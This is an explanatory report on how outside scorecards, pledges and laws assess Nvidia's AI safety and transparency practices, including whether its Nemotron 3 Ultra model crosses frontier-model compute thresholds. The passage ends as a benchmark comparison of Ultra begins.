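# Outside assessments of Nvidia's safety and transparency practices

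## What does Nvidia do, and what kinds of outside assessment apply to it?

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the chips that other companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Jensen Huang, one of its founders, led it for 33 years. He resigned on 12 November 2026, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

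Universities, campaign groups and non-profit research organisations now grade technology companies on how they manage the dangers of their products and how much they disclose. Most of these graders wrote their criteria either for laboratories that train AI models or for manufacturers that buy parts from a long chain of suppliers. Nvidia is partly both, and it also owns shares in several of the laboratories that interest the graders most.

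### Supplier, developer, investor

Nvidia makes nearly all of its money from chips and complete computing systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), its revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that, or about 93%. Hyperscalers, the few firms that run the largest clouds, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-center sales, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises accounted for the remaining $47.5 billion. Sales to this second group grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for hyperscalers. Vera Rubin, the newest generation of Nvidia's data-center hardware, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments.

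Nvidia also supplies software with its hardware, including safety tools for other people's models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which was written for Nvidia, describes two of these tools. NeMo Guardrails is an open-source layer that checks a language model's inputs and outputs and can block either. Garak is a scanner that runs known attacks against a model and reports which ones succeed. Nvidia also runs Garak on its own models before release.

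Nvidia trains AI models too, and gives many of them away. Its main family of language models is Nemotron. On 15 December 2025 it announced Nemotron 3 in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra, along with training datasets and simulated tasks for training such models (Nvidia, 2025). By the company's own measurement, Nano produces text at four times the rate of the previous Nano. In March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, to build open models, the first of which will be the basis for Nemotron 4 (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia released other open models at the same time for robotics, self-driving vehicles and drug discovery, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*. Free models that run well on Nvidia hardware presumably help sell it, although the company presents the work as a service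 to the wider field.

Nvidia's investments are more recent, at least on their present scale. Its holdings in private companies rose in value from $22 billion in January 2026 to $65.5 billion in November, and it spent $58 billion on shares of all kinds in the first nine months of its financial year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026). Observer's *Jensen Huang’s A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026) reports that by February Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI, promised up to $10 billion to Anthropic and bought into Elon Musk's xAI twice. These companies are also customers; Anthropic, for instance, plans to buy up to a gigawatt of Nvidia computing capacity. Critics have asked whether such circular arrangements inflate the apparent demand for chips. Huang replied that Nvidia supplies only a small fraction of the capital the laboratories need.

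Two other commitments tie Nvidia more closely to the companies that build and distribute models. It has guaranteed $105 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, so Nvidia pays if OpenAI cannot. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models, for about $13 billion. Infobae expects the purchase to close in 2027. Outsiders who study open models already depend on that site for many of the files and documents they examine.

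### Terms

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the most capable level of its time, though laws, scorecards and Nvidia each define the term differently.

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the developer doesn't publish the data and code used to build it.

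When customers use a model through Nvidia's servers, the company can record what they do, limit the number of requests and restrict inputs and outputs. It loses those controls once somebody downloads the weights, and Simkin and colleagues accept that a developer then has fewer opportunities to reduce risk. They add that a downloadable model does not always carry more remaining risk than a finished product. The hazards are of a different type, and much of the responsibility passes to whoever builds the model into an application.

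A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Nvidia's is called *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. A model card is a short document in which the developer describes what a single model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail. Nvidia's engineers are supposed to include the results of their risk assessments in the model cards, along with their assumptions about how customers will use each model.

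### Five kinds of outside assessment

Researchers compile a transparency index by listing facts that a developer should disclose and checking whether it has disclosed each one. The best known, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is run by Stanford and other universities and has 100 of these items, called indicators. The researchers use what companies have published, sometimes with a report that a company prepares for them. Scores measure how much a developer discloses, so the developer of a dangerous model can still score high.

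A framework rating grades a company's safety framework against criteria for sound risk management, such as whether the company has set thresholds beyond which a risk is unacceptable and what it has committed to do if a model crosses one. Because raters rely mainly on the framework itself, the grade applies to the company's plan and is weak evidence about its conduct. Nvidia staff know this literature, as Simkin and colleagues cite a rating method that the non-profit SaferAI published in 2024.

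Assessors who run a commitment tracker break a company's public pledge into separate actions and search company websites, model cards, research papers and press releases for evidence that the company carried out each one. They can easily miss work that a company never announced, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as a broken pledge.

An openness measure grades a released model by how much of its weights, code, training data and documentation other people can obtain and reuse, and by the terms of its licence. Assessors have firmer evidence here than usual because they can download the files and read the licence themselves. Safety usually doesn't count directly towards the score.

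Supply-chain and human-rights benchmarks come from an older tradition and cover electronics, clothing and food companies as well as chipmakers. They assess how a company guards against forced labour and other abuses among its suppliers, and some also assess how it deals with harm that customers do with its products. They draw on supplier codes, annual reports and the modern slavery statements that some countries require, and some also use companies' written answers.

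Some scorecards mix these methods, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives AI developers letter grades. Whatever the method, nearly all the evidence comes from documents the company chose to publish. Careful companies that publish little therefore tend to score badly, while a company with good writers may score better than its practices deserve. Outsiders seldom have enough access to tell which kind of company they are assessing.

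### Nvidia's safety pledges

Nvidia has signed three sets of voluntary promises about AI safety.

- 12 September 2023: the White House commitments. Nvidia joined Adobe, IBM, Palantir and four other companies in a second round of promises to the Biden administration, similar to those that Google, Meta and OpenAI had already made, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. There are eight, and none is legally binding. They include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do.
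- 7 February 2025: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nvidia was one of four newcomers on a list that the British government updated that day, as MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported.
- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Huang signed for Nvidia alongside President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

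The Seoul commitments are the most demanding as written. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text with the original signatories, shows that the companies reaffirmed practices much like the eight White House promises and took on new duties. They must define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will stay below them, and, in the extreme case, neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks they cannot reduce below those thresholds. They also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, which opened on 10 February 2025, three days after Nvidia was added to the list of signatories. MLex described Nvidia as principally a hardware developer and noted that Samsung Electronics had already signed, so Nvidia was not the first hardware company to join.

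All of these duties apply only to frontier models, so a company that builds none has promised little more than to publish a framework.

The 2026 accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main terms, which the signatories call four layers of controls and audits for companies "training and deploying frontier models". Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

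Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. The signatories did allow that governments might later turn its terms into law. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. If the companies keep the reports to themselves, the people who compile scorecards will have little new information.

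Some of the terms now have deadlines. On 3 December 2026, officials met representatives of the six companies (SpaceX has replaced xAI, which it bought early in the year). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, which is a looser commitment. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), which reported on the same White House statement.

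On 4 October the US government set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write similar ideas about risk management and independent evaluation into law, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Huang resigned between the signing and the December meeting, so Nvidia will have to meet these first deadlines under an interim chief executive.

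### By which role should Nvidia be judged?

Nvidia is mainly a hardware supplier. Data-center hardware is about 93% of its business, and it probably affects AI safety most through the chips it sells to others. The human-rights benchmarks are relevant to that role. Assessments of its language models matter too, because a company of this size can be a major source of open models even if they are a small part of its business, and people who download Nemotron face the same risks however Nvidia makes most of its money.

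Nvidia has three times signed commitments that governments drew up with the leading AI laboratories in mind, so it seems fair to hold the company to them. Lisa Su, chief executive of the rival chip designer AMD, attended the most recent signing, at the White House, but did not sign. In the 2025 framework, Simkin and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had no frontier models under development. If that is true, most of the Seoul commitments do not apply to it. In June 2026, however, Nvidia marketed Nemotron 3 Ultra as an "open frontier reasoning model".

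Nvidia releases open-weight models, so it makes sense to assess it as an open-weight developer. However, publishing weights earns credit on openness measures while removing some of the controls that framework raters look for. Nvidia's role as an investor goes mostly unassessed, because none of the five kinds of assessment is designed to grade a company for the laboratories it finances.

Whether Nvidia has a frontier developer's obligations therefore depends on what should trigger them. If the trigger is the capability of a company's models, someone has to compare Nemotron with the best models of its day before grading Nvidia. If signing commitments is enough, Nvidia has been obliged to report on its practices since September 2023.

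## Which assessments rate Nvidia, and which leave it out?

Nvidia is missing from the two best-known scorecards for AI developers. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies on how they handle the risks of their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, also left Nvidia out when it graded companies on the promises made at the Seoul summit.

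Other assessors have included Nvidia. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored it and fifteen other companies on their commitments to the White House. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists Nvidia among twelve companies with a published safety framework. Two human-rights benchmarks also cover the company. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Nvidia* (2023) gives it 6.5 points out of 20. KnowTheChain, a resource for investors on forced labour in supply chains, gave it 31 out of 100 in 2020, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NVIDIA Corporation*.

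| Assessor | What it assesses | Edition | Companies | How a company gets in | Nvidia included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices (AI Safety Index) | July 2026 | 9 | Releases the most capable models, or used to and still invests in them; each leading region has at least one company | No |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure (Foundation Model Transparency Index) | December 2025 | 13 | Develops prominent foundation models, and either agrees to take part or is too significant to omit | No, it declined |
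| The Midas Project | Promises made in Seoul (Seoul Commitment Tracker) | February 2025 | 16 | Signed at the summit in May 2024 | No, it signed later |
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments | 2025 | 16 | Signed the commitments | Yes |
| METR | Contents of safety frameworks, without grades | December 2025 | 12 | Published a framework | Yes |
| World Benchmarking Alliance | Human rights, working conditions and ethics | 2023 | Drawn from a list of 2,000 | Counts among the world's most influential companies | Yes |
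| KnowTheChain | Forced labour in supply chains | 2020 | Technology sector | Sells technology products with a global supply chain | Yes |

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, especially AI. Its first index, published in November 2024, covered six companies. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence until 3 June from model documentation, research papers, company policies and news reports. They also sent a 35-question survey to each of the nine companies, and five answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how a company prepares for systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

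Seven outside experts then gave letter grades from A to F in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, the highest grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Axios headlined its report *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

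The Institute says it focuses mainly on companies that "have deployed the most highly capable models currently available". It also accepts companies that did so in the past and are still investing in new frontier systems. It makes sure North America, Europe and Asia are each represented, and it normally keeps any company that qualified for the previous edition.

To apply the test, the staff looked at the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They also considered each company's region and continuing investment in frontier systems.

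Nvidia has little chance of qualifying by any of these routes. The regional rule doesn't help because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI already represent North America, and keeping earlier entrants only helps companies that have been included before. On capability, the April snapshot was taken about two months before Nvidia began to market Nemotron 3 Ultra as a frontier model, so the company's strongest claim to be a frontier developer came too late for this edition. The Institute explains why it chose the companies it included but doesn't discuss any it turned down, including Nvidia.

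The staff use some judgement in choosing companies. They kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence, even though it had no model in the leaderboard's top ten on the selection date. They could presumably have made an exception for Nvidia too, if they had considered it a developer in the same class. They say they plan to cover more companies as the field changes.

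Companies are selected for the index without regard to their pledges and policies, but these count towards the grades of those included. One of the 37 indicators tracks adherence to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Nvidia has signed, and one domain covers safety frameworks. Nvidia has a safety framework, but the index does not assess it. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received grades in that domain (D-, D- and F), although they have published no framework, according to the Institute.

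The index comes out twice a year. The Future of Life Institute lists its last winter edition under December 2025, so the July grades and list of companies may soon be out of date.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues did ask Nvidia to take part, and it declined.

In late April 2025 they contacted 23 companies that develop prominent foundation models, aiming for a mix of company types, model types and regions. They excluded non-profit and academic developers, and companies that had released no foundation model in 2025. Nvidia passed this first screening, so they regarded it as an active developer of some importance. They asked each company to write a report on its flagship model, answering 100 indicators on topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and usage policies.

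Seven companies agreed, down from fourteen the year before: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Nvidia declined, as did 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere and Microsoft. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply.

Wan and colleagues give some of the companies' reasons without saying which company gave which. One company did not see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this sort of transparency unsuitable for a company that sells mainly to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. There is no evidence of whether Nvidia gave the first reason, and Apple or Adobe could equally have given it. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the results, because the top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

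Refusing to take part doesn't always keep a company out of an assessment. Wan and colleagues scored six companies that had submitted nothing, using whatever those companies had published. They chose xAI and Anthropic for their position at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. Nvidia fitted none of these descriptions, at least in their view, so it was left out after it refused. Their criteria for including a company that hadn't submitted anything, a place at the frontier or a gap in coverage, are close to those the Future of Life Institute uses.

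The work involved is probably another reason some companies are left out. The 2025 edition took the team a year, and evidence is hard to gather on a company that doesn't cooperate. The team also tried an automated agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, on the six companies without reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that the team had found for 8. People still had to check its results, because some only looked relevant. If such tools reduce the work of scoring, future editions could include more of the companies that don't cooperate.

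Nvidia does not seem to have received an invitation to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index before 2025. For the first edition, in October 2023, researchers scored ten companies from public information, and Nvidia was not one of them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) names all 19 companies contacted for that edition, and Nvidia is not on the list. The paper notes which of the 14 participants had signed the White House commitments. IBM and Stability AI had signed in the same round as Nvidia, but participants did not have to sign, and several, such as Aleph Alpha and Writer, had not.

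Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face, which shared the index's top score of 85 in 2024 for a code-writing model it developed with ServiceNow and the BigCode project.

In the 2025 edition the average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the indicators changed. Only 9 of the 100 are the same as in 2024, 55 are new, and some of the others were deliberately made stricter. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reports the energy and computing power it used in training. The mix of companies changed too, with newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney among the lowest scorers.

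These results are little help in guessing how Nvidia would have scored. Developers with open-weight flagship models, the group Nvidia would belong to, tended to be more transparent than others, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that did not, partly because they made the effort to collect answers. After the first round of scoring, companies could correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. Nvidia gave up that advantage when it declined, but it also avoided the risk of a poor score.

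The December 2025 edition was the third, and there is no sign yet of a fourth.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project used a much simpler rule and checked all sixteen original signatories soon after their 10 February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. It announced the results on 19 February. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment in public. The project also found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including those that had published something.

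The Midas Project used the list of companies that signed in Seoul and does not mention later signatories. Nvidia joined only three days before the deadline, while the original signatories had almost nine months to write their frameworks. Failing Nvidia for missing that deadline would have been harsh, but The Midas Project does not give this as its reason for leaving Nvidia out.

The tracker is a web page, so the group could have added Nvidia after February 2025, but the grades that other people cite are for the original sixteen signatories. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), refers to the tracker and describes the sixteen as frontier-model developers. They include Samsung, so a hardware company could get a grade if it had signed in time.

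### Assessments that include Nvidia

Wang and colleagues scored Nvidia on the White House commitments because it had signed them in September 2023, regardless of how good its models were. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%.

Some assessments include Nvidia because it has published a safety framework. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one, including Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller developers such as Magic, Naver and G42. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. METR compares the frameworks' contents without grading them. Researchers have separately scored twelve frameworks, including Nvidia's, against 65 weighted criteria.

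Human-rights assessors choose companies by their size, influence or industry. The World Benchmarking Alliance draws on a list of the 2,000 companies it considers most influential, and Nvidia would be hard to leave off such a list. Its *Nvidia CHRB scorecard 2022* (2022) had already rated the company in an earlier exercise. These assessments cover Nvidia as an employer and a buyer of components, and the quality and danger of its AI models do not affect them.

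To be covered by a measure of openness, a developer only has to release a model that the assessors think worth examining.

### How well does the pattern hold?

Assessors generally rate Nvidia when they work from a list that someone else drew up (of signatories, published documents or large companies) and leave it out when they choose the leading AI developers themselves. The Future of Life Institute's index is the clearest example of such an omission. AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, appears to work in a similar way, since the Institute describes it as an evaluation of how leading AI companies try to avert catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, three months before Nvidia announced Nemotron 3, so it would be a poor guide to the company's present models in any case.

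The Seoul Commitment Tracker is an exception. The Midas Project graded companies because they had signed a pledge, but it gave no grade to Nvidia, which had signed the same one. Timing is enough to explain the omission, but it shows that a pledge-based scorecard can be incomplete, because governments can add names to a pledge long after researchers have copied the list. METR's count, made ten months later, includes Nvidia.

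The 2025 transparency index is a partial exception. It initially selected Nvidia and would have scored it if Nvidia had agreed to write a report. Nvidia was left out because it refused and was not considered important enough to score anyway. Microsoft, which signed the White House commitments before Nvidia did, is absent for the same two reasons, even though it is a major technology company.

Seven assessments are too few to establish a firm rule, and they differ in so many ways that other explanations would fit nearly as well. One is publication date, since the scorecards that omit Nvidia were published in 2025 and 2026, while the oldest assessments that include it date from 2020 and 2022. But the two most recent White House and framework comparisons include Nvidia, so publication date can't be the whole explanation. The assessors' selection rules fit the cases better, and in most cases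 the assessors state the rule themselves.

### What can a reader infer from an absence?

Nvidia's absence from the AI Safety Index shows only that, in spring 2026, the Institute did not count it among the companies that develop the most capable models. Nobody on the panel looked at Nvidia's safety practices before the Institute left it out, so its absence does not mean that it passed or that it ranks below Mistral, which does appear in the table. The grades of the laboratories that Nvidia finances do not apply to it either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all received or been promised its money, but their grades of C, C+ and F describe their own conduct.

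Nvidia's absence from the transparency index reflects its decision not to submit a report. It had several weeks to prepare 100 answers, and seven companies of very different sizes submitted theirs. Still, declining to fill in one questionnaire is weak evidence of secrecy. Anthropic also submitted no report, and the researchers found enough in its public documents to put it in the middle group, ahead of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. Nvidia may well publish a good deal that nobody has yet scored against these indicators.

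Nvidia's absence from the Seoul tracker shows only that the company signed late. The other sixteen companies' grades ranged from B- to F, so they don't help estimate what Nvidia's would have been.

Nvidia's absence from three scorecards is also weaker evidence that the company doesn't matter than three independent judgments would be, because the people who make these scorecards rely on each other's work. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on that group's evidence. It also uses AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research, as well as safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that has published the transparency index. A company that all of these groups already follow is easier to assess than one that they don't.

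Leaving Nvidia out matters partly because companies in the transparency index often disclose more as a result of being in it. In 2024 the participants released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and in 2025 the scored companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9. The Future of Life Institute recommends improvements to each company it rates and can show when one backtracks, as it did with the promises to pause. Neither index covers Nvidia, so their readers would not learn from them if its disclosures improved or its framework weakened.

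## Does Nvidia count as a frontier AI developer?

Nvidia says that it does not build frontier models, and the evidence on its largest language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, mostly supports this. An outside review places Ultra below the top tier, and training it almost certainly used less computing power than California's threshold for a frontier developer. Whether Nvidia counts as a frontier developer under the European Union's AI Act is unclear, because it has not disclosed how much computing power Ultra took in total. Nvidia's own definition of a frontier model is weaker support for its position, since hardly any company could ever build a model that meets it.

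### Nvidia's definition

Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence", and say Nvidia is not developing one. Their document applies from August 2025, and Nvidia says it began work on Ultra that December, so the statement may well have been true when they wrote it.

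Suppose the best existing model scores 60 on a test that everyone accepts. By this definition, a laboratory is building a frontier model only if its next model will score above 60. That model would lose its frontier status on release, because it would then be the most advanced model in existence and could not exceed itself. The definition therefore covers a few unreleased models at most at any moment, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would move in and out of it as they overtook one another. A developer could not be sure of its own status, because it learns how strong a model is only after training it and cannot see its rivals' unreleased models.

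Nvidia's wording closely follows a definition in a 2023 British government discussion paper that Simkin and colleagues cite. The British definition and the Seoul commitments both cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but Nvidia's version keeps only "exceeds". This may be careless drafting, but it means that a company whose models only match the most advanced ones has duties under the Seoul commitments, which Nvidia signed, and none under the document Nvidia wrote to honour them.

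Nvidia sets out a second test later in the same document, where it sorts its models into five risk categories and puts frontier models in the highest. A model belongs there if it has "a wide variety of undefined capabilities" or acts as an agent without asking its user for approval. Neither condition involves a comparison with other companies' models. Ultra could plausibly meet the first, since Nvidia's (2026) model card describes it as a general-purpose reasoning and chat model for complex, multi-step agents. Models in the top category need a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. The main page of the model card does not give Ultra's category.

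Simkin and colleagues also argue that a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy are a better guide to risk than the computing power used to train it. Lawmakers have mostly used computing power, which a developer can calculate in advance.

### How much computing power Ultra took

The laws count operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, over the whole of a model's training.

| Law | Which models count | Which companies | Ultra |
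|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Any developer of such a model, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Almost certainly below the line |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Almost certainly below the line |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" class | Abilities that match or exceed the most advanced models; the law presumes these above 10²⁵ operations | Any provider | Unsettled |

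Nvidia has not published the total computation used to train Ultra, but it has published enough to estimate the amount used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's technical report, gives 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of pre-training text and 550 billion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

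6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about two-thirds of the European threshold and one-fifteenth of the American one. Nvidia pre-trained its next-largest model on 25 trillion tokens with 12 billion active parameters, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and the same calculation gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations for that model.

The rule is approximate, particularly for Ultra, which replaces many of the usual attention layers with layers that need less computation. The error hardly matters for the American laws, because pre-training would have taken only 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations even if all 550 billion parameters had been active for every token. Nvidia did most of the arithmetic in a 4-bit number format, which makes each operation less demanding but doesn't reduce the count.

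Computation after pre-training also counts. Nvidia fine-tuned Ultra on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It also trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models and used them to correct Ultra's attempts. To bring the total past 10²⁵, these stages would have had to take about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or half as much as pre-training.

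Synthetic text probably adds little to Ultra's computing total. The EU law's recitals count the computing power used to generate training data, and Nvidia lists about 634 billion tokens of math and code from phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Generating them would have taken roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about 0.3% of Ultra's pre-training. Nvidia does not give the size of many other synthetic datasets, but synthetic text would matter to the total only if most of it were missing from the list.

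The main unknown is how much computing power the teacher models and reinforcement learning used. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* describes the original reinforcement-learning stage as a large pipeline of many steps and says that the public recipe does not fully replicate it, so outsiders can't measure the computing power by following the recipe. No one outside Nvidia can settle whether Ultra passed 10²⁵ operations until the company publishes a figure or a regulator obtains one. Reaching 10²⁶ would have required about fourteen times as much computing power after pre-training as during it, which seems very unlikely.

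### California, New York and Congress

Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers. Nvidia currently earns $500 million in less than half a day, but its revenue alone doesn't make it a large frontier developer, because it must also meet the computing threshold. A company below both thresholds has no mandatory duties but may choose to comply, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* notes.

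If Nvidia did qualify, *SB 53* would require it to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and how users can contact the company. As a large developer, Nvidia would also have to assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to publish a frontier AI framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

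Nvidia does not appear to have published a framework under SB 53. The only Nvidia document on METR's list of safety policies in December 2025 was *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which Nvidia wrote before California passed the law. If the estimate above is right, the law does not require Nvidia to publish another framework.

The law's scope could change, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. The law also recommends that future safety legislation look beyond computing power, since smaller systems may become dangerous too, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Nvidia makes a similar case against computing thresholds in its own document. If legislators accepted that case and based the test on abilities and autonomy, Nvidia would be more likely to fall under the law than it is today.

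New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As a bill, it counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it otherwise, conditions that SB 53 lacks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators later amended the act to follow California more closely. Differences over harm do not affect Nvidia's status, which depends on the size of its models. Other states, including Illinois with SB 315, have also taken up frontier-AI legislation, and Ultra's status will be the same wherever the threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

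A federal law might reach further. *The Frontier Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), the July text of the bill now before Congress, would have a licensed assessor review the safety framework and governance of any "very large frontier developer". It also defines "AI-related development expenditures", which include spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. If spending helps decide which developers count as very large, Nvidia could come closer to qualifying than it does by the size of any single model.

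### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider whose model uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative, based on factors such as benchmark results, number of parameters and number of business users in the EU. Ultra could therefore qualify even if its training stayed below that threshold.

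The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It lifts only the first two duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, provided the weights and information about the architecture are public. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so releasing such a model openly would not excuse Nvidia from the Act's heaviest duties.

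Ultra probably qualifies for the exemption if it falls outside the systemic-risk class. Nvidia released it under OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence that permits commercial use and places no restrictions on outputs. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Nemotron family, acknowledges that the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, has not approved this one. The Act does not require that approval for the exemption, but it does require that people be allowed to use, change and redistribute the model.

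Nvidia has published a training-data summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, which lists 4 June 2026 as the date Ultra entered the EU market. The summary names Nvidia's German subsidiary as the company's authorised representative, though the Act does not require providers that qualify for the open-source exemption to have one. Nvidia may have chosen not to rely on the exemption, or it may be using one form for models with different licences.

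In the same summary, Nvidia ticked "No" to the question of whether it had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of measures that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The question was about the code "that includes commitments to respect reservations of rights", meaning copyright holders' objections to data mining. Nvidia could therefore still have signed only the separate chapter on safety, as xAI did, but there is no sign that it has. Providers that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

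### How Ultra compares with other models

Ultra's abilities matter for the Seoul pledge and the EU's test because both depend on whether a model matches the most advanced ones. Nvidia's technical report compares Ultra with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot and Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba. Its scores are out of 100, and Ultra's are for the full-precision version.

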